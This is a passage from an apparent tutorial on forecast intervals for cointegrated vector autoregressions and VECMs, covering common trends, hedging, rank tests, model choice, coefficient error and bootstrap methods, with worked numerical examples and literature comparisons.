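For the wheat prices, α is (−0.2, 0.1)′ and β is (1, −1)′, so α⊥ can be (1, 2)′ and β⊥ can be (1, 1)′. With no lagged changes, the matrix in brackets is 1 + 2 = 3, and both rows of C are (1/3, 2/3). A northern shock permanently raises both prices by a third of its size, and a southern shock by two-thirds. Southern shocks have the larger permanent effect because the southern price adjusts more slowly. Multiplying C by the current prices of 104 and 101 gives 102 for both, the long-run level that the expected prices approach.

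If the wheat shocks each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, every entry of CΣC′ is 0.91. After 100 steps, the half-width of the 95% interval is 18.7 for the northern price but only 1.7 for the gap.

A forecaster can check the formula numerically by raising the companion matrix to a high power, such as 200, and reading the top-left K by K block. If that block still changes at higher powers, the model may have an explosive eigenvalue or adjust very slowly.

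This result is part of the Granger representation theorem, which extends the Beveridge–Nelson decomposition to cointegrated systems. Engle and Granger made the theorem famous in their 1987 paper. According to *Representation of I(1) and I(2) autoregressive Hilbertian processes* (2017), their proof is incorrect, and the first correct statement and proof, of a modified version, appears to be Johansen's from 1991.

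When the equations include constants, *Cointegrated Matrix Autoregression Models* adds a linear trend to the decomposition, with a slope equal to C times the constants. For wheat constants of 0.6 and 0.3, this confirms the drift of 0.4 per step. The drift shifts the centre of the interval without changing its width. The shift grows in proportion to h, while the width grows with √h, so after 100 steps the prices have risen by 40, about twice the half-width of 18.7. At very long horizons, an error in the drift can therefore matter more than all the simulated shocks.

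Lütkepohl's VECM for German long-term interest rates and inflation illustrates the formula with real data. The model has three lagged changes, a β of (1, −4)′ and an α of (−0.07, 0.17)′. The model's coefficients give a C with rows (1.20, 0.49) for the interest rate and (0.30, 0.12) for quarterly inflation. A surprise rise of one percentage point in the interest rate therefore permanently raises both the interest rate and annual inflation by 1.2 points.

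The 95% interval for the interest rate extends 1.0 percentage point either side of the forecast one quarter ahead. Ten years ahead, CΣC′ implies roughly 8 points either side. That interval would probably reach well below zero, which is a reason to doubt the unit root at that horizon, even if the model describes a few quarters well. The real interest rate is the stationary combination in this model, so the width of its interval stays bounded.

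### Common trends and correlated errors

The matrix C has rank K − r because it maps every shock through K − r common trends. If Σ is non-singular, CΣC′ has the same rank, so the growing part of the uncertainty is confined to K − r dimensions. Since β′C = 0, this part does not affect the r stable relations.

With a single common trend, β⊥ is one column of weights, and CΣC′ equals β⊥β⊥′ times the variance of the shock to the trend. If two series have weights of 2 and 3, their long-run variances are proportional to 4 and 9 and their covariance to 6, so their long-run correlation is 6/√(4 × 9) = 1. As the horizon grows, the forecast errors of any two series with nonzero weights become almost perfectly correlated, positively if the weights have the same sign and negatively if the signs differ. A series with a weight of zero is stationary, so its error variance stays bounded and its correlation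 with the others tends to zero.

The forecast errors of the two fuel prices have a correlation of 0 at week 1, 0.29 at week 2, 0.86 at week 10 and 0.97 at week 50. The shocks are independent, so all of this correlation comes from error correction. In the German model, the shocks to the interest rate and inflation are also almost uncorrelated, at −0.06, but the correlation of the forecast errors still approaches 1. It rises slowly because the variance of one quarter's inflation shock is about nine times the variance that the common trend adds to inflation each quarter.

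With more than one trend, the correlations between forecast errors converge to values that depend on C and Σ. The levels of the firm's sales and workforce have no stable relation in the model, so there are two trends (K − r = 2). Their errors reach a correlation of 0.96, but the interval for the difference between the two levels keeps widening as the horizon grows. A high correlation between long-range errors is therefore not evidence of cointegration. One can test for cointegration by checking whether the variance of the supposed stable combination levels off across the simulated paths as the horizon grows.

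Common trends also limit how much averaging across series reduces forecast error. If 24 series have independent errors with equal variances, the error of their average has a standard deviation about a fifth of that of each series. But averaging hardly reduces the long-horizon error if all 24 follow one trend with equal weights. Zimmermann and Ziel favoured, for most countries, a model with a single slow movement for European electricity demand. In a model like this, errors in the shared component will mostly have the same sign everywhere, so grid operators could not count on unexpectedly low demand in one country to offset unexpectedly high demand in another.

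In *Optimal hedging with the cointegrated vector autoregressive model*, Gatarek and Johansen (2015) note that the risk of holding an asset with a unit root grows without limit as the holding period lengthens. Hedging counters this growth by subtracting one series from another, and they show that the portfolio with the lowest variance approaches a cointegrating relation over long periods. Over short periods, the correlation between the shocks matters more, as Gatarek and Johansen (2014) found in an earlier version of the paper.

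The fuel example shows the change for a dealer who owns one unit of fuel, valued at the retail price, and can sell b units for later delivery at today's wholesale price. The best b is the covariance of the retail and wholesale forecast errors divided by the variance of the wholesale error.

| Weeks ahead | Best hedge, b | Variance without a hedge | Variance with the best hedge | Variance with b = 1 |
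|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 8.67 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 48.67 | 2.59 | 2.67 |

For a one-week holding period, hedging unit for unit doubles the variance, because it adds a wholesale shock that has not yet affected the retail price. Over 50 weeks, the same hedge removes about 95% of the variance. The dealer can find the best hedge ratio b for any holding period by regressing the simulated retail prices at the end of that period on the simulated wholesale prices at the same date.

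## Choosing between a stationary VAR, a VAR in changes and a VECM

The width formulas assume that the model is correct. If the forecaster is wrong about unit roots or cointegration, the intervals can have the right width one step ahead but be far too narrow or too wide at long horizons.

One week ahead, forecasts from a stationary one-lag autoregression with a weekly coefficient of 0.98 and from a random walk with shocks of the same size both have a standard deviation of one unit, where a unit is the standard deviation of one week's shock. At 52 weeks ahead, the standard deviation is 4.7 units for the autoregression and 7.2 for the random walk. If the series is really a random walk, the autoregression's 90% interval contains the outcome a year ahead at most 72% of the time. For a series 10 units above its mean, the autoregression's point forecast is a fall of 6.5 units over the year, while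 the random walk's is no change.

In a short sample, it is hard to distinguish a random walk from a stationary series with a coefficient near 1. With 100 weekly observations, the Dickey–Fuller test, the standard test for a unit root, rejects the random walk at the 5% level only if the estimated coefficient is below about 0.86, which rarely happens when the true coefficient is 0.98. Using the unadjusted estimate is also risky, because least squares estimates from 100 observations of a random walk average about 0.95. With a coefficient of 0.95, the forecast standard deviation at h = 52 is only 3.2 units, and the 90% interval then covers the random walk's actual value at most 53% of the time.

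By comparison, the choice of divisor for Σ̂ changes the West German intervals by about 5%.

### What each model assumes

| Model | Assumption | Intervals at long horizons | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary VAR (r = K) | Every series returns to a fixed mean | All level off | Intervals are too narrow, and forecasts return to a mean that does not exist |
| VAR in changes (r = 0) | Every series has a unit root, and no combination is stable | Those for levels and for gaps between series keep widening | Forecasts leave gaps open that would close, and intervals for the gaps are far too wide |
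| VECM (r between 0 and K) | The series share K − r trends and have r stable relations | Those for levels keep widening, those for the stable relations level off | Forecasts hold together series that drift apart, and intervals for the gaps are too narrow |

An unrestricted VAR in levels can represent all three cases, but its estimates tend to make series with unit roots look stationary.

The fuel prices show how omitting a long-run relation distorts forecast intervals. The retail price closes half of its gap to the wholesale price every week. A VAR in changes with no lags has no error-correction term, so it treats each closing of the gap as a new, permanent shock. The table compares its simulated intervals at week 50 with the intervals that its actual forecast errors would justify.

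| | 95% half-width simulated by the VAR in changes | Half-width its actual errors justify | Half-width from the correct VECM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail price | 17.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Gap between the prices | 22.6 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The point forecast of the retail price is almost as good as the VECM's, but its interval is about a quarter too wide. The interval for the gap is five times too wide. Adding one lag to the model reduces the simulated half-width for the gap only to 16.8.

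Conversely, imposing a relation that does not exist makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose the two prices are independent random walks, but by chance the estimates imply that the retail price closes a tenth of the gap each week. The half-width of the VECM's 95% interval for the gap levels off at 6.4, but the correct half-width at week 50 is 19.6, so the VECM's interval for that week would contain the outcome less than half the time.

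### The rank test

Johansen's method gives K eigenvalues, which are large for stable combinations and close to zero for random walks. To test whether the rank is at most r, the trace test adds up the eigenvalues that should then be close to zero:

−T Σᵢ ln(1 − λ̂ᵢ), summed over i = r + 1, …, K

The forecaster first tests r = 0. If the statistic exceeds its critical value, the forecaster tests r = 1, and continues until a test does not reject. Suppose two series with 100 observations have eigenvalues of 0.20 and 0.02. The statistic for r = 0 is 24.3 and the one for r = 1 is 2.0. With an unrestricted constant, the 5% critical values are about 15.5 and 3.8, so the test selects a rank of 1. The critical values depend on the number of common trends and on the constants and trends in the model, and they do not come from the usual chi-squared tables. Watson (1994) surveys this and other tests for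 cointegration.

The test often misses slow adjustment. If the retail price closed a tenth of its gap each week, the larger eigenvalue would be about 0.10 in a very long sample. With 100 observations and a second eigenvalue of 0.02, the statistic for r = 0 would be 12.6, too low to reject. With 200 observations, the same eigenvalues would give 25.1.

A stationary series counts as a stable relation by itself. If a system contains prices, wages and a stationary unemployment rate, a rank of 1 may therefore reflect only the unemployment rate rather than a stable relation between prices and wages. The estimated weights in β usually show whether this is the case.

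Simulations suggest that a cointegrating rank that is too low (too many unit roots) harms point forecasts less than one that is too high. Brandner and Kunst (1990), in *Forecasting vector autoregressions*, examined a three-variable system in which some models had too many common trends. Christoffersen and Diebold cite their advice that, when in doubt, imposing too many unit roots is less harmful than imposing too few. Christoffersen and Diebold also draw on two later studies of a four-variable VAR(2) with two unit roots and two stable relations. Imposing three unit roots did not reduce overall accuracy at any horizon, and imposing four did not reduce it at long horizons.

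Imposing too many unit roots usually makes the long-horizon intervals for individual series too wide, which is often a safer mistake than making them too narrow. It can also make the interval for the gap between two series too wide to be useful.

### Does imposing cointegration improve forecasts?

Engle and Yoo's 1987 simulations, in *Forecasting and Testing in Cointegrated Systems*, seemed to show that imposing cointegration improves forecasts at long horizons. They compared an error-correction model with an unrestricted VAR in levels for two cointegrated series. The error-correction model had smaller mean squared errors from about six steps ahead. This fits the intuition that a long-run relation should help most at long horizons.

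Christoffersen and Diebold argue that cointegration does little to improve long-horizon forecasts of the levels. Cointegration helps because today's gap predicts how the series will move as the gap closes. At long horizons, the gap is predicted to return to its mean, whatever its size today. Today's gap therefore changes the forecast by a bounded amount, while the error variance of the levels grows without limit.

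In their example, x is a random walk and y is the same walk plus noise. Suppose the noise and the walk's shocks both have variance 1. The cointegrated system then forecasts y h steps ahead with an error variance of h + 1, while the best forecast of y from its own past has an error variance of h + 1.62. Both methods forecast x with an error variance of h. The usual accuracy measure, the trace mean squared error, is the sum of the error variances of all the series.

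| Steps ahead | Sum of error variances, separate forecasts relative to system | Variance of the error in y − x, separate relative to system | Christoffersen and Diebold's measure, separate relative to system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1.62 | 1.31 |

By the usual measure, the loss from ignoring cointegration is 21% at the first step and only 1% at step 50. Yet the separate forecasts predict the gap between the series worse at every horizon. Christoffersen and Diebold therefore propose a measure that adds the squared errors in the r stable combinations to those in the one-step changes of the K − r remaining series. By this measure, the loss stays at 31%. They prove that the cointegrated system keeps an advantage at long horizons in general.

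Engle and Yoo's earlier simulations compared the cointegrated system with a VAR in levels, which imposed neither cointegration nor unit roots. Christoffersen and Diebold simulated 4,000 samples of 100 observations and added a VAR in changes, which imposes unit roots but not cointegration. At long horizons it forecast the levels as well as the cointegrated system did, while the VAR in levels did worse as the horizon grew. The cointegrated system's advantage over the VAR in levels therefore came from imposing unit roots. By the new measure, the VAR in changes was worse than the cointegrated system at every horizon.

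The new measure is one choice among many, as the paper acknowledges. It gives an error in the gap the same weight as an error in a one-step change, and it requires the weights in β to be known. A refiner whose profit depends on the margin between two prices has good reason to use it, but someone who needs only the level of one series has little.

Their results concern the actual errors of point forecasts, not simulated intervals. They prove that the error variance for the gap stays bounded even when each series is forecast separately. In the fuel example, the VAR in changes also has bounded errors for the gap, but its simulated interval for the gap keeps widening. A forecaster who wants joint probabilities therefore has more reason to model cointegration than the debate about point forecasts suggests.

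Siliverstovs, Engsted and Haldrup (2002), in *Long-run forecasting in multicointegrated systems*, extend the argument to stocks and flows. A firm's production and sales may be cointegrated, and the accumulated difference between them is its inventory, which may also have a stable relation to sales. Assuming known coefficients, they find no long-horizon gain from the full system under the usual measure, but a clear gain under Christoffersen and Diebold's. When they add a penalty for errors in the relation between inventory and sales, the gain grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. This is because a separate forecast of production can leave a small, constant error in the predicted gap with sales, which accumulates in the inventory forecast.

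Results on real data are mixed. In *Assessing forecast performance in a cointegrated system* (1996), Hoffman and Rasche find that knowing the rank improves some forecasts, generally at longer horizons, and that the gain depends on how the data are transformed. They compare against a VAR in levels, among other models, so part of the gain may come from imposing unit roots. Christoffersen and Diebold cite the same study as evidence that cointegration does little for long-horizon accuracy. In *A vector error-correction forecasting model of the US economy* (2002), Anderson, Hoffman and Rasche used six variables and four stable relations. Their forecasts of individual series in the 1990s were about as accurate as those of government agencies and private forecasters. On measures that account for how the errors move together, the VECM was somewhat more accurate than a random walk.

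### When a root is close to one

The theory above assumes that the forecaster knows the number of unit roots. In *VAR, Error Correction and Pretest Forecasts at Long Horizons*, Stock (1996) argues that roots at or near one make both point forecasts and intervals difficult when forecasting about four years ahead from 20 to 40 years of data. Testing for unit roots before choosing a model may not solve the problem, and can lead to large errors and undesirably wide intervals.

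More data may help less than one would hope. *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing* notes that a root close to one relative to the sample size often describes a persistent series better. Unit root tests cannot reliably detect such a root even in large samples. Breaks in a series can also look like long memory, in which the effects of shocks fade very slowly.

A false restriction may also give better forecasts than an imprecise estimate. *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)* (2004) derives the boundary at which a random walk and an estimated autoregression have the same expected squared error. The boundary depends on the horizon and on how close the root is to one. If the root is close enough to one for the given horizon, the random walk forecasts better even though the series is stationary.

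### Forecast intervals over 150 years

The most direct evidence on intervals comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Lunsford and West used 136 annual series of roughly 150 years each, covering ten variables, each for 7 to 18 countries. They fitted six single-series models to the first 48 years of each series and forecast its average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward one year at a time, repeating the exercise to the end of the data.

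Lunsford and West treated growth rates, inflation and equity returns as plausibly stationary, and interest rates, real exchange rates and the ratio of investment to GDP as plausibly non-stationary. The table gives the median coverage of their 68% intervals for four of the models. The fractional model allows any degree of persistence between that of a stationary series and that of a random walk.

| Model | Stationary, 10 years | Stationary, 25 years | Stationary, 50 years | Non-stationary, 10 years | Non-stationary, 25 years | Non-stationary, 50 years |
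|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values around a mean | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| One-lag autoregression | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Fractional model | 73% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 39% | 33% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The autoregression and the fractional model did best for the stationary variables up to 25 years ahead, and the random walk did best for the non-stationary ones. No model was reliable at 50 years. The autoregression's 40% coverage for non-stationary variables is an example of the levelling-off problem in real data. It occurred even though Lunsford and West corrected the coefficient for bias and switched to a random walk whenever the estimate reached 1.

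Intervals can also be too wide. For stationary variables 10 years ahead, the random walk's intervals were typically 6.6 times as wide as those of the model with independent values, compared with 1.4 times for the autoregression. Lunsford and West also computed Winkler scores, which add a penalty to the interval's width when the outcome falls outside it. The random walk's scores were about three times as bad as the autoregression's for stationary variables, and about the same for non-stationary ones.

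Coverage rates varied widely around the medians. For the random walk and non-stationary variables at 25 years, the middle half of the rates ranged from 39% to 84%. The 136 series also provide limited evidence, because each contains at most four separate 25-year periods, and wars and inflations hit many countries at once. The study supports treating persistent variables as if they had unit roots, but it did not test a VAR or VECM, so it does not show whether adding stable relations between the variables would improve the intervals.

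### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Chen and Wang forecast monthly US inflation, industrial production growth and the federal funds rate up to 12 months ahead. They use a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, fitted separately for each horizon, and two transformers (a type of neural network). The linear regression is similar to a VAR because it uses past values of all three series. The regression and one transformer predict the change from the latest value, while the other transformer predicts the level directly. The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points for 2020 to 2024.

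| Series and horizon | Linear regression, predicts the change | Transformer, predicts the change | Transformer, predicts the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, 1 month | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Interest rate, 12 months | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.23 |
| Inflation, 1 month | 3.37 | 3.68 | 3.33 |
| Inflation, 12 months | 4.15 | 5.22 | 4.20 |
| Production growth, 1 month | 27.99 | 33.54 | 27.08 |
| Production growth, 12 months | 11.17 | 29.28 | 11.06 |

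Starting from the latest value improved forecasts of the interest rate, the most persistent series. Between the two transformers, it made forecasts of inflation and production growth worse. One would expect this pattern from the unit-root question, but the transformers also differ in other ways, and Chen and Wang warn against attributing the gap to any single feature. They score only point forecasts, so the comparison gives no information about intervals.

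Differencing can also discard useful information about an interest rate. *MACROCAST* (2026) tests a Bayesian VAR, which pulls the coefficients towards values chosen in advance, on series transformed to be stationary. Its error in forecasting the federal funds rate one month ahead was 1.56 times the benchmark's. The paper points to the transformation as the reason this result is worse than earlier ones.

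*Rethinking Portfolio Risk* (2025) applies a VECM to the volatilities of financial assets. The VECM was more accurate than a traditional covariance method at horizons of 5 to 30 minutes and 5 to 30 days, but its advantage narrowed at the longest horizons. This narrowing is consistent with Christoffersen and Diebold's argument, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of cointegration.

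### A decision procedure

1. **Measure the persistence.** Fit a VAR in levels and find the largest eigenvalue of its companion matrix. If it is well below 1 in a reasonably long sample, use the stationary VAR. If it is above about 0.9, unit roots are a serious possibility, especially since small samples tend to understate it.
2. **Consider what the series measure.** Growth rates usually return to a mean. Prices, exchange rates and output in levels often do not. For interest rates, a unit root is more plausible over a few years than over ten.
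3. **Test the rank.** Use the same lags, constants and trends as in the forecasting model. The result points to one of the three models.
4. **Check each relation.** Keep it if theory supports it, or if the evidence is strong and the weights barely change when the sample does. Otherwise reduce the rank by one. If theory supplies the weights, fix them.
5. **Simulate the two most plausible models.** Compare their intervals at the horizon that matters, for the gaps as well as the levels. If they are similar, either model will do. If they differ, compare their forecasts on past data.
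6. **If the data cannot decide, pool the paths.** Take equal numbers from each model and compute the quantiles from the combined set. In the weekly example, if the series starts at its mean, the pooled 90% interval has a coverage of 83% if the series is a random walk and 97% if it is stationary. The stationary model alone would have 72% in the first case.

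## Allowing for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients

Even if the forecaster has chosen the right model, its coefficients are only estimates. The width formulas and simulated paths so far use these estimates as if they were exact. The resulting intervals, called plug-in intervals, are usually too narrow. The shortfall is small for a small stationary VAR with a long sample, but it can be large for a model with many lags or a forecast far ahead.

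### Shocks and coefficient error

Let y*(h) be the forecast that the true coefficients would give, and ŷ(h) the forecast from the estimated ones. The forecast error then has two parts:

y(T+h) − ŷ(h) = [y(T+h) − y*(h)] + [y*(h) − ŷ(h)]

The left bracket is the weighted sum of future shocks, with covariance matrix Σy(h). The right bracket is the coefficient error, which depends only on data up to the forecast origin. Future shocks are independent of those data, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their covariance matrices add up. For a stationary VAR, Lütkepohl derives the large-sample approximation

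Σŷ(h) = Σy(h) + Ω(h)/T

Ω(h) is the sum, over all i and j from 0 to h − 1, of the terms

tr[(F′)ʰ⁻¹⁻ⁱ G⁻¹ Fʰ⁻¹⁻ʲ G] ΦᵢΣΦⱼ′

Here F is the companion matrix with an extra row and column for the constant, and G is ZZ′/T, the average product of the right-hand-side variables. One step ahead, the sum has a single term and the trace is the number of coefficients per equation, so

Σŷ(1) = Σ(T + Kp + 1)/T

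Each coefficient in an equation therefore adds about 1/T of the shock variance to the one-step error variance. This gives a rough test for an extra lag. With three series and 73 observations, going from one lag to two raises the ratio of error variance to shock variance from 77/73 to 80/73, so the second lag improves the forecast only if it reduces the shock variance by more than about 4%.

For the three-variable model with eight lags and 52 observations, the factor is 77/52, or 1.48. If the forecaster also divides the residual covariance by T, the estimated shock variance is only 27/52 of what it should be. The plug-in variance is then too small by a factor of 77/27, or 2.9, and a nominal 95% interval would contain only about 75% of outcomes. Coverage may be even lower, because Lütkepohl warns that the approximation may not hold in small samples. If the 24 lagged values were independent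 normal variables, regression theory would give a factor of 1.96 instead of 1.48. For the West German model, with seven coefficients and 73 observations, the approximation gives 1.10 and regression theory gives 1.11.

The formula also averages over possible starting points. For a single series with one lag, a constant and 100 observations, coefficient error adds about 1% to the one-step variance if the latest value is at the mean, and about 5% if it is two standard deviations away. The increase occurs because the error in the lag coefficient is multiplied by the latest value's distance from the mean. With estimated coefficients, a forecast made during a crisis is therefore less certain than one made in a normal year, even if the shocks have the same variance.

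### The West German intervals

The table gives the half-widths of the 95% intervals for West German growth in the first two quarters of 1979, in percentage points. The corrected figures are Lütkepohl's, and the plug-in figures follow from the covariance matrices in the same example.

| Series | Forecast, Q1 | Plug-in, Q1 | Corrected, Q1 | Forecast, Q2 | Plug-in, Q2 | Corrected, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
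| Investment | −1.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Income | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Consumption | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The correction adds 10% to the variances in the first quarter and 6% in the second, so the intervals widen by about 5% and 3%. The correction shrinks because these series return quickly to their means, and the lag coefficients matter less as the series approach them.

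Lütkepohl also compares the forecasts for all four quarters of 1979 with the actual values. Investment and income stayed well inside their intervals, but two of the four consumption values fell outside. If the twelve outcomes were independent, two or more would fall outside their intervals about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence against the model.

### Coverage in simulated samples

To test the correction in small samples, Lütkepohl generated 1,000 data sets from a VAR(2) with two series and normal shocks. For each data set, he estimated the coefficients, computed one-step intervals and checked whether they contained the next value. These are the shares that did, with the two series separated by a slash:

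| Observations | Nominal coverage | Plug-in intervals | Corrected intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 85.2% / 84.2% | 88.1% / 86.9% |
| 30 | 95% | 90.5% / 90.4% | 93.4% / 92.7% |
| 30 | 99% | 98.4% / 96.5% | 99.4% / 97.8% |
| 100 | 90% | 89.6% / 88.5% | 90.3% / 89.1% |
| 100 | 95% | 94.7% / 93.9% | 95.2% / 94.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 98.9% / 98.3% | 99.1% / 98.5% |

With 30 observations, the 95% plug-in intervals missed almost twice as many outcomes as they should have, and the correction removed more than half of the excess misses. With 100 observations, the excess was small. The simulation error of a coverage rate near 95% is about 0.7 percentage points, so most of the differences at that sample size could be due to chance.

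Coefficient error explained only part of the shortfall in coverage. With the true shock covariance matrix, uncorrected 95% intervals from 30 observations covered 92.6% and 91.8% of outcomes. Having to estimate the matrix lowered coverage further, to about 90.5%. A forecaster can allow for this by using Student's t distribution instead of the normal. With 25 degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.06, which adds roughly one percentage point of coverage.

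### Persistent series and longer horizons

The small correction for the West German data does not carry over to persistent series. For a single series with one lag and a constant, the approximation simplifies to

Ω(h)/T = (σ²/T) [h²ρ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ + ((1 − ρʰ)/(1 − ρ))²]

The term with h² comes from the error in the lag coefficient and shrinks toward zero as the forecast approaches the mean. The other term comes from the error in the estimated mean and persists at long horizons. The next table shows how much the two terms together add to the plug-in variance with 100 observations.

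| ρ | 1 step ahead | 4 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 7% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 7% | 25% | 39% |

A persistent series crosses its mean only a few times in 100 observations, so the sample contains little information about the mean. The large-sample approximation also becomes unreliable as ρ approaches 1.

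The same idea extends to cointegrated systems. In simulations, a correction derived from Johansen's form of the VECM improves forecast intervals in small samples if the cointegrating rank is correct. Errors in the long-run weights β usually contribute little to forecast uncertainty because they shrink in proportion to 1/T, while errors in the adjustment speeds and short-run coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Errors in the constants can contribute far more than errors in β.

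### Estimated drift

Take a random walk with drift, Δx(t) = ν + u(t), where the shocks have variance σ². The estimate of ν is the average of the T observed changes, and its variance is σ²/T. The forecast h steps ahead adds h times this estimate to the latest value, so its error is the sum of h future shocks plus h times the error in the drift. The variance is

hσ² + h²σ²/T = hσ²(1 + h/T)

The shocks partly cancel each other, so their contribution to the forecast variance grows only in proportion to h. The drift error is the same at every step, so it never cancels. The two contributions are equal when h = T. Beyond that point the drift error dominates, and the interval widens almost in proportion to h instead of √h.

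With 80 quarterly observations and σ = 1, the effect on a nominal 95% interval is as follows.

| Quarters ahead | Plug-in half-width | Half-width with drift error | Actual coverage of the plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 94% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 92% |
| 40 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 89% |
| 80 | 17.5 | 24.8 | 83% |

More frequent data over the same period do not improve the estimate of the drift. The average change is the last value minus the starting value, divided by T, so the observations in between have no effect on it. Twenty years of monthly data therefore give no better an estimate than twenty annual changes.

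In a VECM with an unrestricted constant, the drift of the common trend behaves in the same way. The wheat prices have an estimated drift of 0.4 per step and a long-run shock variance of 0.91. If the estimate comes from 100 observations, its standard error is 0.095, so the true drift could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. After 100 steps, the half-width of the interval for each price is then 26.4, compared with 18.7 when the drift is known. The drift error hardly affects the gap between the prices, because the common trend moves both equally. Putting the constant inside the long-run relation removes the drift error, because it assumes that the drift is zero.

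### Bias towards faster mean reversion

Ω(h) measures how much the estimates scatter around the true coefficients. It does not allow for bias, and least squares underestimates persistence in small samples.

The bias arises largely because the regression estimates the mean from the same data. A persistent series may spend the whole sample above its true mean. The sample mean will be too high as well, and the series will then appear to cross it and return to it more often than it really returns to the true mean. For one series with one lag and a constant, the average error in the coefficient is approximately

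−(1 + 3ρ)/T

With ρ = 0.9 and 100 observations, the estimate of ρ averages about 0.863. At that value, a gap from the mean appears to halve in less than five steps, when it actually takes between six and seven. The simulated intervals are also too narrow, by 9% at eight steps and by 14% in the limit.

One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. The forecaster can estimate it with a formula, or by simulating many samples from the fitted model, refitting the model to each and comparing the average new estimate with the original. If the new estimates average 0.04 less than the original, the corrected coefficient is the original plus 0.04. The correction can push the largest eigenvalue of a stationary model to 1 or above. A common rule is then to shrink the correction until the model is stationary again, which makes sense only if the series really is stationary.

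### A bootstrap that re-estimates the model

Adding Ω(h)/T gives an interval for each date, but it does not produce paths. To include coefficient error in simulated paths, each path needs its own plausible set of coefficients. Fresoli, Ruiz and Pascual (2015), in *Bootstrap multi-step forecasts of non-Gaussian VAR models*, get these by refitting the model to artificial data, extending a method that Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, proposed for single series. With normal shocks, the procedure is:

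1. Fit the VAR to the actual data.
2. Starting from the first p observed values, run the fitted model forward for T steps with random shocks. This gives an artificial sample of the same length as the real one.
3. Fit a VAR to the artificial sample and keep its coefficients.
4. Go back to the last p values of the actual data. From there, simulate one future path with the coefficients from step 3 and new shocks.
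5. Return to step 2 for the next path.

In their own version, Fresoli and colleagues draw the shocks from the model's rescaled residuals instead of a normal distribution.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. The artificial sample supplies only the coefficients, and its last values are unrelated to the present state of the economy. Earlier methods made each artificial sample end at the actual latest values by generating it backwards in time. That requires a backward version of the model, which some models don't have. Where one exists, its errors are generally independent over time only if the shocks are normal. Fresoli and colleagues prove that the forward method gives the correct predictive distribution for a stationary VAR as the sample grows, without assuming normal shocks.

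Re-estimating the coefficients on artificial samples also repeats the bias. If the true coefficient is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.863, the artificial samples come from a model with a coefficient of 0.863, and the refitted coefficients average about 0.83. The paths would return to the mean even faster than those of the plug-in simulation. The forecaster should therefore correct the estimated coefficients before generating the artificial samples, and then correct each refitted set.

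For a VECM, each refit uses the same rank, and its coefficients are converted to a VAR in levels as usual. The paths then reflect uncertainty about the adjustment speeds, the long-run weights and the drift, but not about the rank or the number of unit roots. Lutz Kilian extended the method by choosing the lag order again in every artificial sample, so the paths also reflect uncertainty about the number of lags.

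### How well the bootstrap works

Fresoli and colleagues tested the method on three two-variable models. The largest eigenvalue was 0.5 in the VAR(2), 0.89 in the VAR(5) and 0.97 in the VAR(10), which was nearly cointegrated. The shocks came from a normal distribution, a t distribution with five degrees of freedom or a skewed chi-squared distribution. For each of the nine combinations, they generated 2,000 samples of 100 observations and another 2,000 of 300, chose the lag order by AIC and corrected the coefficients for bias. They then forecast one to eight steps ahead and checked the forecast regions against 5,000 simulated outcomes.

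Their main regions are boxes that should contain both series at once with a probability of at least 95%. For two series, the sides of such a box are separate 97.5% intervals. With 100 observations, the results were:

- For the VAR(2), all methods had coverage close to 95%. The normal intervals covered slightly too little when the shocks were not normal.
- For the VAR(10) with normal shocks, the plug-in boxes covered less than those of every method that allowed for coefficient error.
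- For the two persistent models, the bootstrap boxes stayed close to 95% at short horizons but covered less as the horizon grew, especially for the VAR(10).
- The forward and backward bootstraps performed about equally well.

Re-estimating the coefficients on bootstrap samples changes the forecast intervals little when the model is small and has low persistence. It helps most when the model has many lags and high persistence, but even then coverage falls as the horizon lengthens, so the bootstrap is unlikely to correct long-range intervals fully.

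The same comparison on US inflation, unemployment and output growth gave a similar ranking. Fresoli and colleagues fitted the models to moving windows of 100 quarters and compared 148 forecast boxes per horizon with the actual outcomes. The boxes that assumed normality contained the outcome clearly less often than the bootstrap boxes, with or without the large-sample correction for coefficient error. The data were also inconsistent with normal shocks, so coefficient error cannot explain the whole difference.

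Refitting a small VAR a few thousand times takes little computing time. For larger exercises, *Stationary Bootstrap Based Multi-Step Forecasts for Unrestricted VAR Models* proposes a resampling method that needs less computation and reports coverage at least as good as that of the forward and backward methods.

### Bayesian draws

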